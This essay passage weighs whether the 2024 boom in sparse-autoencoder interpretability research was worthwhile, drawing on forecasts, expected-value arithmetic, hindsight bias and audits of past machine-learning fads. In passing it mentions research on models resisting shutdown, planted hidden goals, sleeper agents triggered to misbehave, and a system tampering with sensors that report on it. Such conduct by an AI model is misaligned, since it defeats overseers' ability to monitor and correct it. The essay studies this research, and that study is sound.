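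Lee Sharkey's group turned to this approach while SAEs were still popular. Garriga-Alonso says the group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons about what concepts in a language model are. Its first method appeared in January 2025, two months before Google DeepMind's announcement. That June, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called the method impractical because it took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement worked on models only slightly larger and more complex than those the first method could handle.

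In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the first decomposition of a full language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method searches for the deletions that do the most damage instead of deleting pieces at random. They used the pieces to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her", then changed how it predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand. The pieces gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders and were about as easy to interpret. The pieces also showed less feature splitting, in which a method breaks one concept into several narrower ones.

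These results are promising but very early. Gemma 2 9B is more than 130 times larger than that network, and the hand edit is only a proof of concept. Accuracy at a given sparsity is also the kind of score that misled people about SAEs, although testing with the most damaging deletions makes a high score harder to get.

No practical method existed in 2024, though more people working on it then might have found one sooner. Work has grown since, at least by the crude measure of author count, from three on the June 2025 paper to eight on the 2026 one. Three of the eight were at MATS, including Bart Bussmann, who had earlier helped design Matryoshka SAEs. Sharkey had also worked on SAEs, as an author of the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. So SAE research delayed this alternative at most slightly, and it also trained some of the people who developed it.

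### Behaviour and written reasoning

Black-box research studies what models do and write, without looking at their activations. This work does not seem to have been neglected in 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 14 outputs for Google DeepMind. At least four concern model behaviour or written reasoning, including the study of shutdown and two papers on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Only one is mainly about SAEs, and it reports their failures. OpenAI's list includes work on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and Anthropic's includes tests of whether models would act against the companies using them.

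Much of this research couldn't have started earlier. OpenAI didn't release its first model trained to reason at length in writing until late 2024, when the SAE craze was well advanced. The growth of this work in 2025 therefore looks like a response to new models, and the retreat from SAEs explains little of it.

A few people did move directly, including Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had both worked on Gemma Scope before they wrote the shutdown study. Other behavioural questions, such as how often chatbots flatter their users or whether auditors can uncover a planted goal, didn't need a reasoning model, so an interpretability researcher could have studied them in 2023. But AI companies also have commercial reasons to study how their products behave, so one more researcher probably added less to behavioural research than to work on probes.

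### The theory of agency

Agent foundations is theoretical work on what it means for something to have goals, to reason about itself, or to keep the same aims as it becomes more capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that pioneered the subject, looked for problems that would remain unsolved even if aligning AI were much easier. It deliberately avoided tying this research directly to applications.

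*What just happened?* dates the shift toward more empirical work to around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015. Christiano then argued for preparing for AI built with existing methods and no new insight into intelligence. The essay says he was right about how AI would develop but framed the choice too narrowly. MIRI and Christiano both seem to have valued an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch. The essay expresses hope that this understanding could instead help align neural networks that other people build without it.

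The SAE boom can't have caused a shift that began about eight years earlier. MIRI's own growing pessimism probably did more to discourage recruits, since newcomers who trusted its leaders had reason to expect the work to fail. There is also little sign that SAE researchers moved into theory after the boom. The prominent researchers who left SAE work moved to probes, model behaviour and weight decomposition.

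Theoretical alignment research had too few people with the right training, and they had few ways to tell whether they were making progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses a common doubt about Christiano's more recent theoretical work. It argues that progress in deep learning has come from experiments and crude tricks, so progress in aligning neural networks probably will too. The same essay calls mechanistic interpretability probably the most widely respected direction in the field. Interpretability also had manageable projects for newcomers, while theory was a hard problem with few visible results.

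### Searching where the light is

In December 2024, John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers had chosen the wrong problems to work on. He compared them to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. In his view, the field rewards work on easy problems, whether or not humanity needs them solved to survive.

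His main explanation doesn't assume bad faith. In it, two newcomers each spend a few months on a research problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob chooses debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. As this happens many times, the field fills up with people like Bob. This would happen even if his problem didn't matter, because funders can see progress much more easily than importance.

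Wentworth adds that the heads of AI companies will favour safety researchers whose views let the companies keep racing. He also thinks that many newcomers shy away from the hardest problems. A third character, Carol, wonders how to train a system that might tamper with the sensors reporting on it. She sees nowhere to begin, so she returns to an easier problem and justifies the switch afterwards. Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thinks brings in ordinary science students when the hard problems need roughly the technical breadth of someone with a physics PhD. He wants the field to recruit people with that breadth into a largely separate community.

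SAE research fits the story of Bob quite well. Researchers could steadily produce tangible results, and they did so before anyone had shown what the results were good for. But several groups also ran tests that SAEs could fail, and a leading team then changed its plans, whereas Bob would be expected to carry on. Wentworth could answer that the team moved to probes, which are even easier, but an explanation that fits both staying with SAEs and leaving them is hard to test.

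He didn't aim the charge mainly at interpretability. In the comments under the post, he said that most interpretability research was poor, but that the pressures on what became popular there did not seem too bad. He thought the field might be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as he expected. Critics of the SAE boom who cite him therefore need their own argument that work on SAEs was an example of the streetlight effect.

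One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* gives it −4 points and argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to problems people can make progress on. The reviewer also says that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, and that most of his complaint is a difference of taste. Another later reviewer gives it +4 and finds the account of flinching insightful, but adds that researchers can do great work by following a well-developed curiosity, without starting from the problem they want to solve.

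Both sides of the disagreement over easy problems could be right, since they may have different researchers in mind. Suppose solving a core problem is worth 100 and solving an easier one is worth 1. If a newcomer has a 0.1% chance of solving the core problem in a year and a 30% chance of solving the easier one, the expected value of her year is 0.1 on the core problem and 0.3 on the easier one. For a specialist with a 1% chance at the core problem, the expected value of a year on it is 1.

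If Wentworth is right about the skills that theory requires, the neglect of theory is harder to blame on SAEs, because most of the newcomers who trained SAEs could have contributed little to theory. The boom might still have hurt theory by taking money or by attracting the few people who could have done it, but that group is much smaller than 50 to 100 people.

Adam Shai also defends the mainstream, though he disagrees with much of it. He has said that its great strength is finding things in real networks and demonstrating worrying behaviour in real models. He thinks dissenters should show that their ideas work in a concrete experiment or model, partly because this is how they would discover their own mistakes. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, points out that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth replied that he was worried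 about how successfully the poor work spread.

The appeal to results is a good argument against leaving theory untested, but a result can be easy to check and still mean little, as the accuracy scores of SAEs showed. A lack of results also doesn't show that a hard problem is a bad choice. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity to the finished theory, and a funder watching in the fifth year would have had trouble telling him from someone who was stuck. The survey *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so it is also likely to miss some of the work Wentworth wants.

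### How good would the alternative have needed to be?

Suppose 50 researcher-years went into SAEs that might have gone elsewhere, and count the average output of one of those years as 1. If a share s of that time came from people who would otherwise have done no alignment research, only 50 × (1 − s) researcher-years would have reached the other agenda. The boom was a net loss if each of them would have produced more than

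1 / (1 − s)

If nobody would have left, the alternative only had to be slightly better than SAE research. If 60% would have left, each of the remaining 20 researcher-years had to produce 2.5 times as much as a year of SAE research to match the original 50.

This calculation treats all researchers as equally productive, which makes the boom look better than it should, because experienced researchers were the least likely to leave. Suppose instead that senior people contributed ten of the 50 researcher-years, that each of those years was worth four newcomer-years, and that none of the seniors would have left. The SAE work was then worth 10 × 4 + 40 = 80 newcomer-years. If the field would have lost 60% of the total time, the other agenda would have received ten senior years and ten newcomer years, worth 10 × 4 + 10 = 50 newcomer-years. To match the SAE work, it would have needed to be 80 / 50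 = 1.6 times as productive.

| Share of the time that would have left alignment | Productivity needed, relative to SAEs, if all researchers are equal | Productivity needed if ten years are senior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 2.0 |

In the bottom row, every newcomer would have left. Even then, the boom would have been a net loss if the alternative were more than twice as productive, because the seniors account for half the value. The newcomer argument is therefore weaker than it looks from a headcount.

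Nobody seems to have measured what share of newcomers would otherwise not be working on safety. Nanda's remark about such people in interpretability suggests that the share is large, but the careers of the MATS cohorts from before the boom suggest that many newcomers would have come anyway. Any estimate from 20% to 60% seems defensible.

Two other assumptions in the table could change the answer considerably. First, it leaves out what newcomers did later. In the version with equal researchers and 60% leaving, suppose 30 people who would have left each spent a year on SAEs, and ten of them then stayed in alignment for another three years. That adds 30 researcher-years to the boom's side, and if those years are as productive as the others, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 4. Second, the table uses the average SAE year. If the 50 researcher-years came from late joiners who contributed only a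 fifth of the average, the original threshold falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and even mediocre work elsewhere would have been better.

The other agenda can also become crowded. Suppose the first ten researcher-years spent on probes were worth 4 each and any beyond that were worth 0.5. Moving all 50 would have produced 40 + 20 = 60, a little more than the 50 from SAEs. If 40% had left, the remaining 30 would have produced 40 + 10 = 50, the same as SAEs. If more than 40% had left, the SAE boom would have produced more, even though the best work on probes was four times as valuable as work on SAEs.

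A critic has a stronger case for moving only the ten researchers to probes. If the other 40 had stayed on SAEs, the total would have been 40 + 40 = 80. Those ten could all have been established researchers who were never going to leave the field, so the newcomer argument doesn't apply to this version of the complaint.

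## Could the disappointments have been foreseen?

A critic who blames ten experienced researchers for spending 2024 on SAEs instead of probes has to show that they could have known in 2023 or 2024 that probes were the better choice, not just that this was easy to say in 2025. Several people did warn in those years that interpretability researchers seldom compared their tools with simpler ones, which supports the critics on this one point. But none of the best-known critics seems to have forecast that SAEs would lose to linear probes, and two of them had become more hopeful about SAEs by the end of 2024.

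### How knowing the result changes the verdict

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Readers who weren't told how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in a stalemate, and each group rated the ending it was given as more likely than the uninformed readers did. In a second experiment he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but they still couldn't set it aside. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The bias appeared again in a 2021 replication of the second experiment with 890 people.

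Hindsight bias can make a reasonable research bet look foolish. In the earlier worked example, the new method had a 20% chance of working, and ten researchers spent 10 on a test worth about 15. If the method fails and people later think its chance was always 5%, they will value the test at a quarter as much, about 3.75, and the researchers will seem to have wasted most of their effort from the start.

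Outcome bias distorts judgments of a decision even when nobody disputes the odds. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had 20 students rate decisions in 15 short cases. In one, a physician operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. It gave him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, against 10 without surgery, so by this arithmetic the decision was a good one. Across the cases, the students rated the same decisions as better when they turned out well, although they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. A replication with 692 people, published in 2023, found the same bias. A funder could likewise accept that SAEs had a 20% chance of working and still think less of an applicant because she tried them and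 they failed.

Another difficulty with SAEs is that the results keep changing. The news in March 2025 was that probes had outperformed SAEs. Since then, Peng and colleagues have defended SAEs as tools for discovery, and Jørgensen and Hansen have disputed the verdict on steering. Anyone judging the decisions of 2023 by their results would have to keep revising that judgment, even though the decisions haven't changed.

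Outcomes carry some information even when nobody recorded the odds. Suppose a researcher says that a method has a 20% chance of success, and you think the true chance is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. If the method fails, the probability that she was too optimistic rises only from 50% to 54%, because failure was likely either way. If it succeeds, the probability that she was right rises to 80%. One failed long shot is therefore very weak evidence that the person who backed it judged badly, though ten in a row would be fairly good evidence.

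### Early doubts

Stephen Casper, first author of the 2023 review of RLHF's limits, began a series of twelve posts on the forum LessWrong (as scasper) on 9 February 2023, seven months before the first of the two SAE papers. The first post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), argues that a wide gap separates interpretability research from engineering. Casper thought that if the research was supposed to help align highly intelligent systems, it should already have been producing more tools that helped with real problems.

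Casper was doubting the field in general, and could hardly have predicted the fate of the SAE boom, which had not started. But his complaint about testing turned out to be right. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described much the same fault in its own SAE research. Casper didn't claim the point was original, and in *EIS XIII* (2024) he cited people who had been making it since 2016. Anyone who joined the SAE boom in 2024 could have read that interpretability tools needed to beat other methods at something useful.

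In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, published a broader attack on interpretability. He argued that whatever people wanted to do with it, they could probably do better without it, and that using it to detect deception was out of reach. He also thought too large a share of junior researchers were working on it, and he wrote this before SAEs drew in more people.

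Around the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed the essay and graded each claim by how confident he still was in it. He still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat more classical methods on a realistic task. But he had become more optimistic about the field, mainly because of SAEs. Friends had tried the idea earlier without success, and he was surprised at how well it now worked. He wrote that he had been too confident about whether anyone could ever list a model's concepts. He also thought he had underrated methods that work directly on activations, and was very surprised that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger.

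Segerie's general rule fitted many of the negative results that followed a few weeks later, but it was a poor guide to choosing between methods, because a student who followed the 2023 essay would probably have avoided probes as well as SAEs. His specific objections to SAEs were not about how they compare with probes. He pointed out that an SAE trained only on text that never triggers a hidden behaviour would have no feature for that behaviour, which matters for safety whether or not SAEs beat probes on ordinary prompts.

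### The predictions with odds attached

Unlike most of the critics, Casper put numbers on his predictions. On 5 May 2024 he gave odds on ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do. The prediction site Manifold has the full list in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. He thought it almost certain that people would look at what activated the entries and judge whether it made sense (99%), and that the researchers would turn some hand-picked entries up or down (95%). He gave 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task. The other seven were harder, and included finding and fixing a harmful behaviour (25%) and detecting unusual inputs by how badly the SAE reconstructs them (15%).

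The paper came out on 21 May. Casper judged that it did the first three things and none of the other seven. He gave it 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it didn't, where p was his probability, for a total of −0.74. That total equals the number of successes minus the sum of his probabilities, or 3 − 3.74. It therefore measures how the paper did against his expectations, and is little help in judging his forecasts. The forecasts were good in that all ten fell on the right side of 50%, though he admitted he had been wrong about such work before.

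Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed, and began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability research was partly "safety washing", meaning work that makes a company look careful without making its products safer. The score is weak evidence for that, because his probabilities for the seven harder items add up to 1, so he expected only one success. If the items were independent, there was about a one-in-three chance of none. Some readers also defended the choice of experiments. One commenter pointed out that outsiders could compare SAEs with other methods, but only a company like Anthropic could find out whether SAEs worked on a very large model.

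On 11 October 2024 Casper published eight more predictions, this time about the next SAE paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. A result counted only if it was competitive with suitable existing methods.

| What the paper would do with SAEs | Casper's odds |
|---|---|
| Find and manually fix a harmful behaviour that was represented in the SAE's training data | 60% |
| Find new kinds of input that exploit the model | 20% |
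| Detect anomalies | 20% |
| Find and manually fix a harmful behaviour that was convincingly absent from the SAE's training data | 15% |
| Fine-tune the model through a few changes to the SAE's coefficients | 15% |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model, not hand-picked ones | 15% |
| Attack the model through its SAE entries, or train it to resist such attacks | 10% |
| Make the model resist harmful behaviours absent from the SAE's training data | 10% |

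Someone who expected SAEs to lose to baselines would not have given these odds. The eight probabilities add up to 1.65. If the predictions were independent, they imply an 87% chance that the next large paper would show at least one competitive use. Even if they were closely linked, the chance was at least 60%. Nanda had set up a public prediction market on whether anyone would use SAEs on a practical task within a year and beat the baselines. It stood at 63%, which Casper thought was surprisingly low. Five months before Google DeepMind announced its retreat, he even wondered whether he should have spent less time worrying that interpretability would fail and more on what would happen if it succeeded.

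Evidence against Casper's most confident prediction came that same autumn, when SAEs did worse than simpler methods in the unlearning study. The next prominent paper to put SAEs to practical use was Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published on 13 March 2025, in which teams hunted for a planted goal. The teams were looking for a problem, not fixing it or attacking the model, so on a strict reading the paper met none of the eight predictions. On that reading, Casper's rule gives it −1.65, a bigger shortfall than in May. Yet SAEs turned out to be good at finding problems, a use his list had left out. The paper contained one of the best results for SAEs so far, and when Casper returned to his predictions that year, he titled the post "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability".

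A member of Google DeepMind's team had spotted another weakness at the time. He wrote that if the team got a good result on any one of the eight, it would probably publish that result by itself, so a forecast about "the next paper" depended on how a group divided up its work. He advised Casper to predict what would happen by a fixed date. Nanda's market did have a fixed date, and by its short description it arguably came out in favour of SAEs, because Movva and colleagues reported in February 2025 that an SAE beat three baselines at finding hypotheses in text, though few people who joined the boom to make AI safer had been hoping for that result.

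### What supporters expected

Supporters made fewer numerical predictions. When the May 2024 paper came out, Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team, told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz went much further and claimed in a policy document that recent advances had resolved the problem of AI models being black boxes. Casper thought Anthropic's confident headlines had encouraged such claims, while several of his readers blamed only Andreessen Horowitz.

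Researchers closer to the work were discussing the method's faults before the negative results of early 2025. In *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an invited talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Nanda discussed how well SAEs had worked over the past year and their biggest problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was still enthusiastic in April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's announcement. He wrote that recent advances had opened a "tantalizing possibility" of understanding models before they became overwhelmingly powerful.

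Nanda has since told 80,000 Hours that he used to think SAEs "could be a game changer" and were therefore worth a lot of effort. He also remembers thinking, when he entered the field, that its larger ambition had a good chance of failing. If he remembers correctly, he knew he was making a long-shot bet. But he said this after the results were in, and memory is open to hindsight bias too. In another study from 1975, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the odds of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher odds than they actually had to the events they believed had taken place. An estimate written down in October 2023 would settle what Nanda thought then, but he doesn't seem to have published one.

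### Was it "entirely foreseeable"?

In December 2025, Dan Hendrycks commented under Google DeepMind's essay on pragmatic interpretability that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, blamed "genius worship" of Olah for the approach's long dominance. He has a better claim to foresight than most people who say this, because he deliberately left interpretability out of a list of research problems in 2021 and criticised it in writing afterwards. In October 2023, the same month *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, he and colleagues published a paper on representation engineering, a competing approach that later did better. It starts from a chosen concept and finds the direction for it, much as probing and steering do.

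None of this is a forecast that SAEs would fail at particular tasks, and Hendrycks gave no odds in his comment. He was answering an essay in which the team said it had given up on nearly complete reverse engineering of neural networks, so he may have been commenting on that goal. If supporters already thought it would probably not be reached, they and Hendrycks disagreed less about the odds than about whether the odds were good enough to justify trying.

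In the worked example, the first three researchers recognise a working method 90% of the time, so having them test it is worthwhile if its chance of working is above about 4%. Using all ten is worthwhile if the chance is above about 13%. A critic who gave SAEs only a 10% chance of working could therefore still have wanted a small team to try them. To show that nobody should have tried them, the critic would have needed good reasons to put the chance below 4%, and general doubts about interpretability aren't enough.

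Hendrycks's complaint about dominance is much stronger. However likely the method is to work, the last seven researchers in the example add less than they cost, because the first three have already done most of the testing. People could see that too many researchers were working on SAEs without foreseeing that SAEs would disappoint. Segerie had already complained about crowding in interpretability, and the compiler of the 2023 survey of the field had made the same complaint more tentatively.

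Nanda drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. He told 80,000 Hours that he is now much less confident that he can predict which complex techniques will matter. The forecasting record supports him. The odds Casper gave in October 2024 were too high for the kinds of result he listed, and Segerie was surprised first by SAEs and then by probes. Nanda's own team wrongly predicted the result of its harmful-intent experiment.

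Still, SAEs' failure to be a game changer is only a weak reason for his loss of confidence. If he had given them a 20% chance, he should have expected disappointment four times in five. He would have a stronger reason if he had privately thought success likely, but without a recorded estimate nobody, including him, can check. Unpredictability is also a convenient explanation for someone who led part of the boom, because it implies that nobody could have done better. But it doesn't explain the choice of tests. Nanda says his view changed because he asked what people could do with SAEs instead of whether SAEs were on track to give a full account of a model. Casper had been urging researchers to ask about practical uses since February 2023.

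### Failures that teach and bets that get lucky

A lesson from a failed method counts in favour of having tried it only if the lesson changed what people did and they couldn't have learned it with fewer resources. Defenders of failed methods often say that the field learned from them, but this is a poor defence because even a badly designed experiment nearly always teaches somebody something.

The SAE boom produced both kinds of learning. The harmful-intent experiment helped change Google DeepMind's plans, but nobody knew what to do differently after seeing the 2024 reconstruction scores. Saying "we learned from it" about the whole boom gives both results equal credit.

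Success can hide a bad decision in the same way. Suppose one team spends 10 on an idea with a 20% chance of being worth 100, and another spends 10 on an idea with a 2% chance of being worth the same. The first team's bet has an expected profit of 10, and the second team's has an expected loss of 8. If the first fails and the second succeeds, funders who look only at results will back the second team again. The problem gets worse when many teams try long shots, because the few that succeed write the histories. If a hundred teams made the second bet, together they would spend 1,000 and win about 200, but outsiders would mostly hear about the two that succeeded.

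The commercial success of RLHF makes early work on it look prescient, but doesn't refute the argument that alignment researchers took it up too early. Whether they did depends on what people could have known in 2017 about how soon models would grow.

### Judging a bet by its records

The fairest way to judge a research bet is by three things that the researchers write down before they start: the odds, the test and the stopping point. For SAEs in late 2023, a note of half a page would have been enough. It might have read like this, with invented numbers:

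- **Odds:** a 20% chance that SAEs will detect harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds better than the best linear probe.
- **Test:** both methods on jailbreaks absent from the training data, on a task where the probe makes enough mistakes to leave room for improvement.
- **Stopping point:** if SAEs haven't won on any of three such tasks within six months of the first good SAEs for a chat model, all but two people move to other work. They come back if a new design catches up with the probe on the same tasks.

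Whether the research succeeded or failed, a reviewer can then ask whether the odds were reasonable given the evidence available that year, whether the researchers could have learned from the test that they were wrong, and whether they stopped when they had said they would. A team that gave SAEs a 20% chance of working, ran the comparison and stopped on time made a good decision, even though the work produced nothing useful. A team made a poor decision if it put the chance at 90% based on a demonstration and never ran the comparison, even if it came across a useful application two years later that everybody should use.

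The real participants had parts of such a record. Casper's October list had odds and baselines but an unreliable deadline. Nanda's market question had a test and a date, with odds set by whoever chose to trade. Google DeepMind's team had a clear expectation for its harmful-intent experiment and reported that the expectation was wrong, so one can judge that experiment fairly well. The team published no odds or stopping point for its larger decision to spend much of 2024 on SAEs, so anyone judging that decision has to rely on what people remember.

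Written records also have limits, because a grant applicant has a reason to inflate the odds and a single result is seldom enough to show that she did. Even twenty results may not be enough. If she makes twenty bets that each have a 20% chance, four should succeed on average, but anything from one to seven would be unsurprising. A rival whose bets each had a 10% chance would expect two successes, so their records could easily look alike. Reviewers therefore have to judge the reasons for the odds as well as the numbers, preferably before they know the result.

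A strict stopping point could also end work shortly before an unplanned discovery. Under the note above, most people would have left SAEs before anyone used them to explain which headlines attract clicks. But the two people who stayed could have found that use, since it took only a small team and one decent SAE. They could then have written a new note, with its own odds and test, and asked others to join them.

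## How do passing fashions in mainstream machine learning compare?

Mainstream machine learning has had many method booms, and researchers have checked how much of the reported progress in some of them was real. Four such audits appeared between 2017 and 2020. Three found that newer versions of a method had much smaller advantages over older or simpler ones when all were tested on equal terms. The fourth found the published results too inconsistent to compare. Yet all four methods work, and people still use them in 2026. The audits are therefore better evidence that too many researchers joined than that the methods weren't worth trying. They also cover only booms that somebody thought worth auditing, and a list that began with famous successes would look very different.

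### Old methods that nobody had tuned

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It is useful for searching picture collections or matching faces. The network learns by minimising a loss, a formula that scores its mistakes. The contrastive loss, from 2006, penalises matching images whose lists are far apart and non-matching images whose lists are too close. By 2019 researchers had proposed many alternatives, and many papers claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

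Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 13 loss functions from 2006 to 2019 on three standard image collections, of birds, cars and products sold online. They used the same network throughout, gave each loss 50 rounds of tuning, kept the test images out of the tuning, and averaged ten runs. They scored each loss by how often the image closest to a given one showed the same kind of thing. The 2006 loss came first on birds, at 68.1%. The best newer loss scored 85.5% against its 81.8% on cars, and 76.2% against its 73.1% on products, which are relative gains of 4–5%.

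The old losses had looked bad because hardly anyone had run them properly. Some of the low scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only half as many pairs as images in each training batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. Most later papers copied those scores. Some newer losses were also tested with a better network. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, while competing papers had used GoogleNet. Before any training on the bird images, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on them and GoogleNet 41.1%. Most papers had also chosen their settings by checking results on the test images.

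Neural architecture search had a similar problem. In this method, a program proposes network designs, tests them, and uses the results to propose better ones. The natural baseline is to pick designs at random, but earlier papers had tried between one and 24 random designs. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS, a leading search method. They trained many designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and so on. This let them try over 300 designs on a language task and over 700 on an image task. In a second version, all the designs shared one set of weights, which further reduced the computation needed to try each one.

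| Search method | Language task (perplexity) | Image task (% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in an earlier paper | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| ENAS | 56.3 | 2.89 |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76 |

Lower is better in both columns, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The ENAS figures are its developers' own, and Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce the one for language. DARTS still beat random search with early stopping, but its lead on the language task fell from 3.7 points to 0.7, about a fifth of what was reported, and its lead on the image task fell from 0.53 to 0.27, about half. Random search with shared weights came slightly ahead of DARTS on language, though it did worse in a second run, at 56.5. A hand-designed network had the best language score, 54.4, helped by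 a component that the searched networks lacked.

### Variants that tied, and papers that nobody could compare

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. GANs were introduced in 2014, and researchers went on to propose many new losses, the functions that training tries to minimize. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven losses, two of them from the original paper, on four collections of small images. They tried 100 random settings for each loss on each collection, then retrained the best version 50 times. This would have taken one graphics processor almost seven years. They used FID, a statistical distance between the generated images and real ones, so lower scores are better. Given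 enough tuning, nearly all the losses reached similar scores, and the researchers found no evidence that any consistently beat the better of the two original ones.

Their results favor the newer models a little more than that conclusion suggests. Wasserstein GAN, from 2017, had a lower average than the original on all four collections. On handwritten digits, the averages were 6.7 and 6.8, a gap well within the variation between runs. On celebrity faces, they were 41.3 and 55.0, and a refinement of Wasserstein GAN reached 30.0, so some of the progress was real. Lucic and colleagues also used nearly the same network design for every loss, and they warn that larger and more complex images might show larger differences.

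The literature on pruning, which deletes some of a trained network's weights to make it smaller or faster, was in a worse state. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* but couldn't work out which method was best. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and even the most common combination of dataset and network appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one. Some researchers had also rediscovered old ideas. An influential 2015 paper, for instance, reintroduced a 1989 method that deletes the smallest weights.

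Blalock and colleagues then pruned over 800 networks themselves and found that the ranking of methods changed with the network, the dataset and the amount of pruning. They accepted that pruning works, since several methods can shrink a network a great deal with little loss of accuracy. But a pruned network rarely beats one with a better design.

### How a tie comes to look like progress

Researchers can report improvements that aren't real without being dishonest. Suppose a new loss is exactly as good as the old one, and that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who reports the best of ten runs for the new loss and the average score for the old one will, on average, find an improvement of about 1.5 points. If twenty groups do this with equally good losses, they can publish twenty improvements without the field making any progress. Musgrave and colleagues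 note that improvements in metric learning were often only a few points, and that most papers gave no range of error.

Changing the network brought larger gains than changing the loss. On the bird dataset, the 13 losses spanned about five points. Before any training on birds, the BN-Inception network was already ten points better than GoogleNet. A researcher who wanted better image search would have done well to use any available loss and look for a better network. Blalock and colleagues' comparison of pruning with better designs suggests the same.

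Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) suggest in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* that a "plethora" of losses and designs appeared because GANs had succeeded in many applications but nobody had a good measure of how they failed. SAE research in 2024 was in much the same position.

However, GANs had generated recognisable images and pruning had shrunk networks before most of the variants appeared. The audits tested whether the newer versions were better, while the tests of SAEs against simpler baselines also raised the question of whether the method was useful at all. The history of machine learning therefore supports the claim that researchers who join a boom late add little, but it is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs were a good bet in 2023.

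### What became of the four methods

The research criticised in the audits continued. Five years after the first audit of GANs, *StudioGAN* (2022) brought 30 existing GANs into one software library and still warned against practices that led to unfair evaluation. By then, diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, were replacing GANs as the leading way to generate images. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) acknowledges that GANs have often been harder to scale up than competing models.

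GANs keep one advantage because they produce an image in a single pass through the network. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, reached an FID of 2.18 this way on a standard test (lower is better). In their comparison, the best diffusion model scored 1.35 but needed 500 passes. DiT, an earlier and influential diffusion model, scored 2.27, also with 500 passes.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that the field gave up on some improvements too easily. They think a reputation for unstable training did lasting harm to GAN research, and that popular GANs still resembled a design from 2015. They started from a variant of the loss that had performed poorly on its own and added two penalties to steady the training. In a test with 1,000 kinds of image, this combination produced all of them, while the conventional loss with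 the same penalties produced 693. With a modern network, their method also generated faces better than an older GAN of similar size, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78.

A tie in 2017 was therefore weak evidence that no change to the loss could ever help. But researchers lost little by giving up on such changes early, because those who moved to diffusion models found a method that made better images.

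In metric learning, one of the variants, InfoNCE, became a standard tool. It trains a network to pick the right match from a set of candidates. Musgrave and colleagues trace the same formula to 2016 under another name. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), many models that turn data into comparable lists of numbers now train with it. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses it for text search, with eight candidates at a time in the later stages of training.

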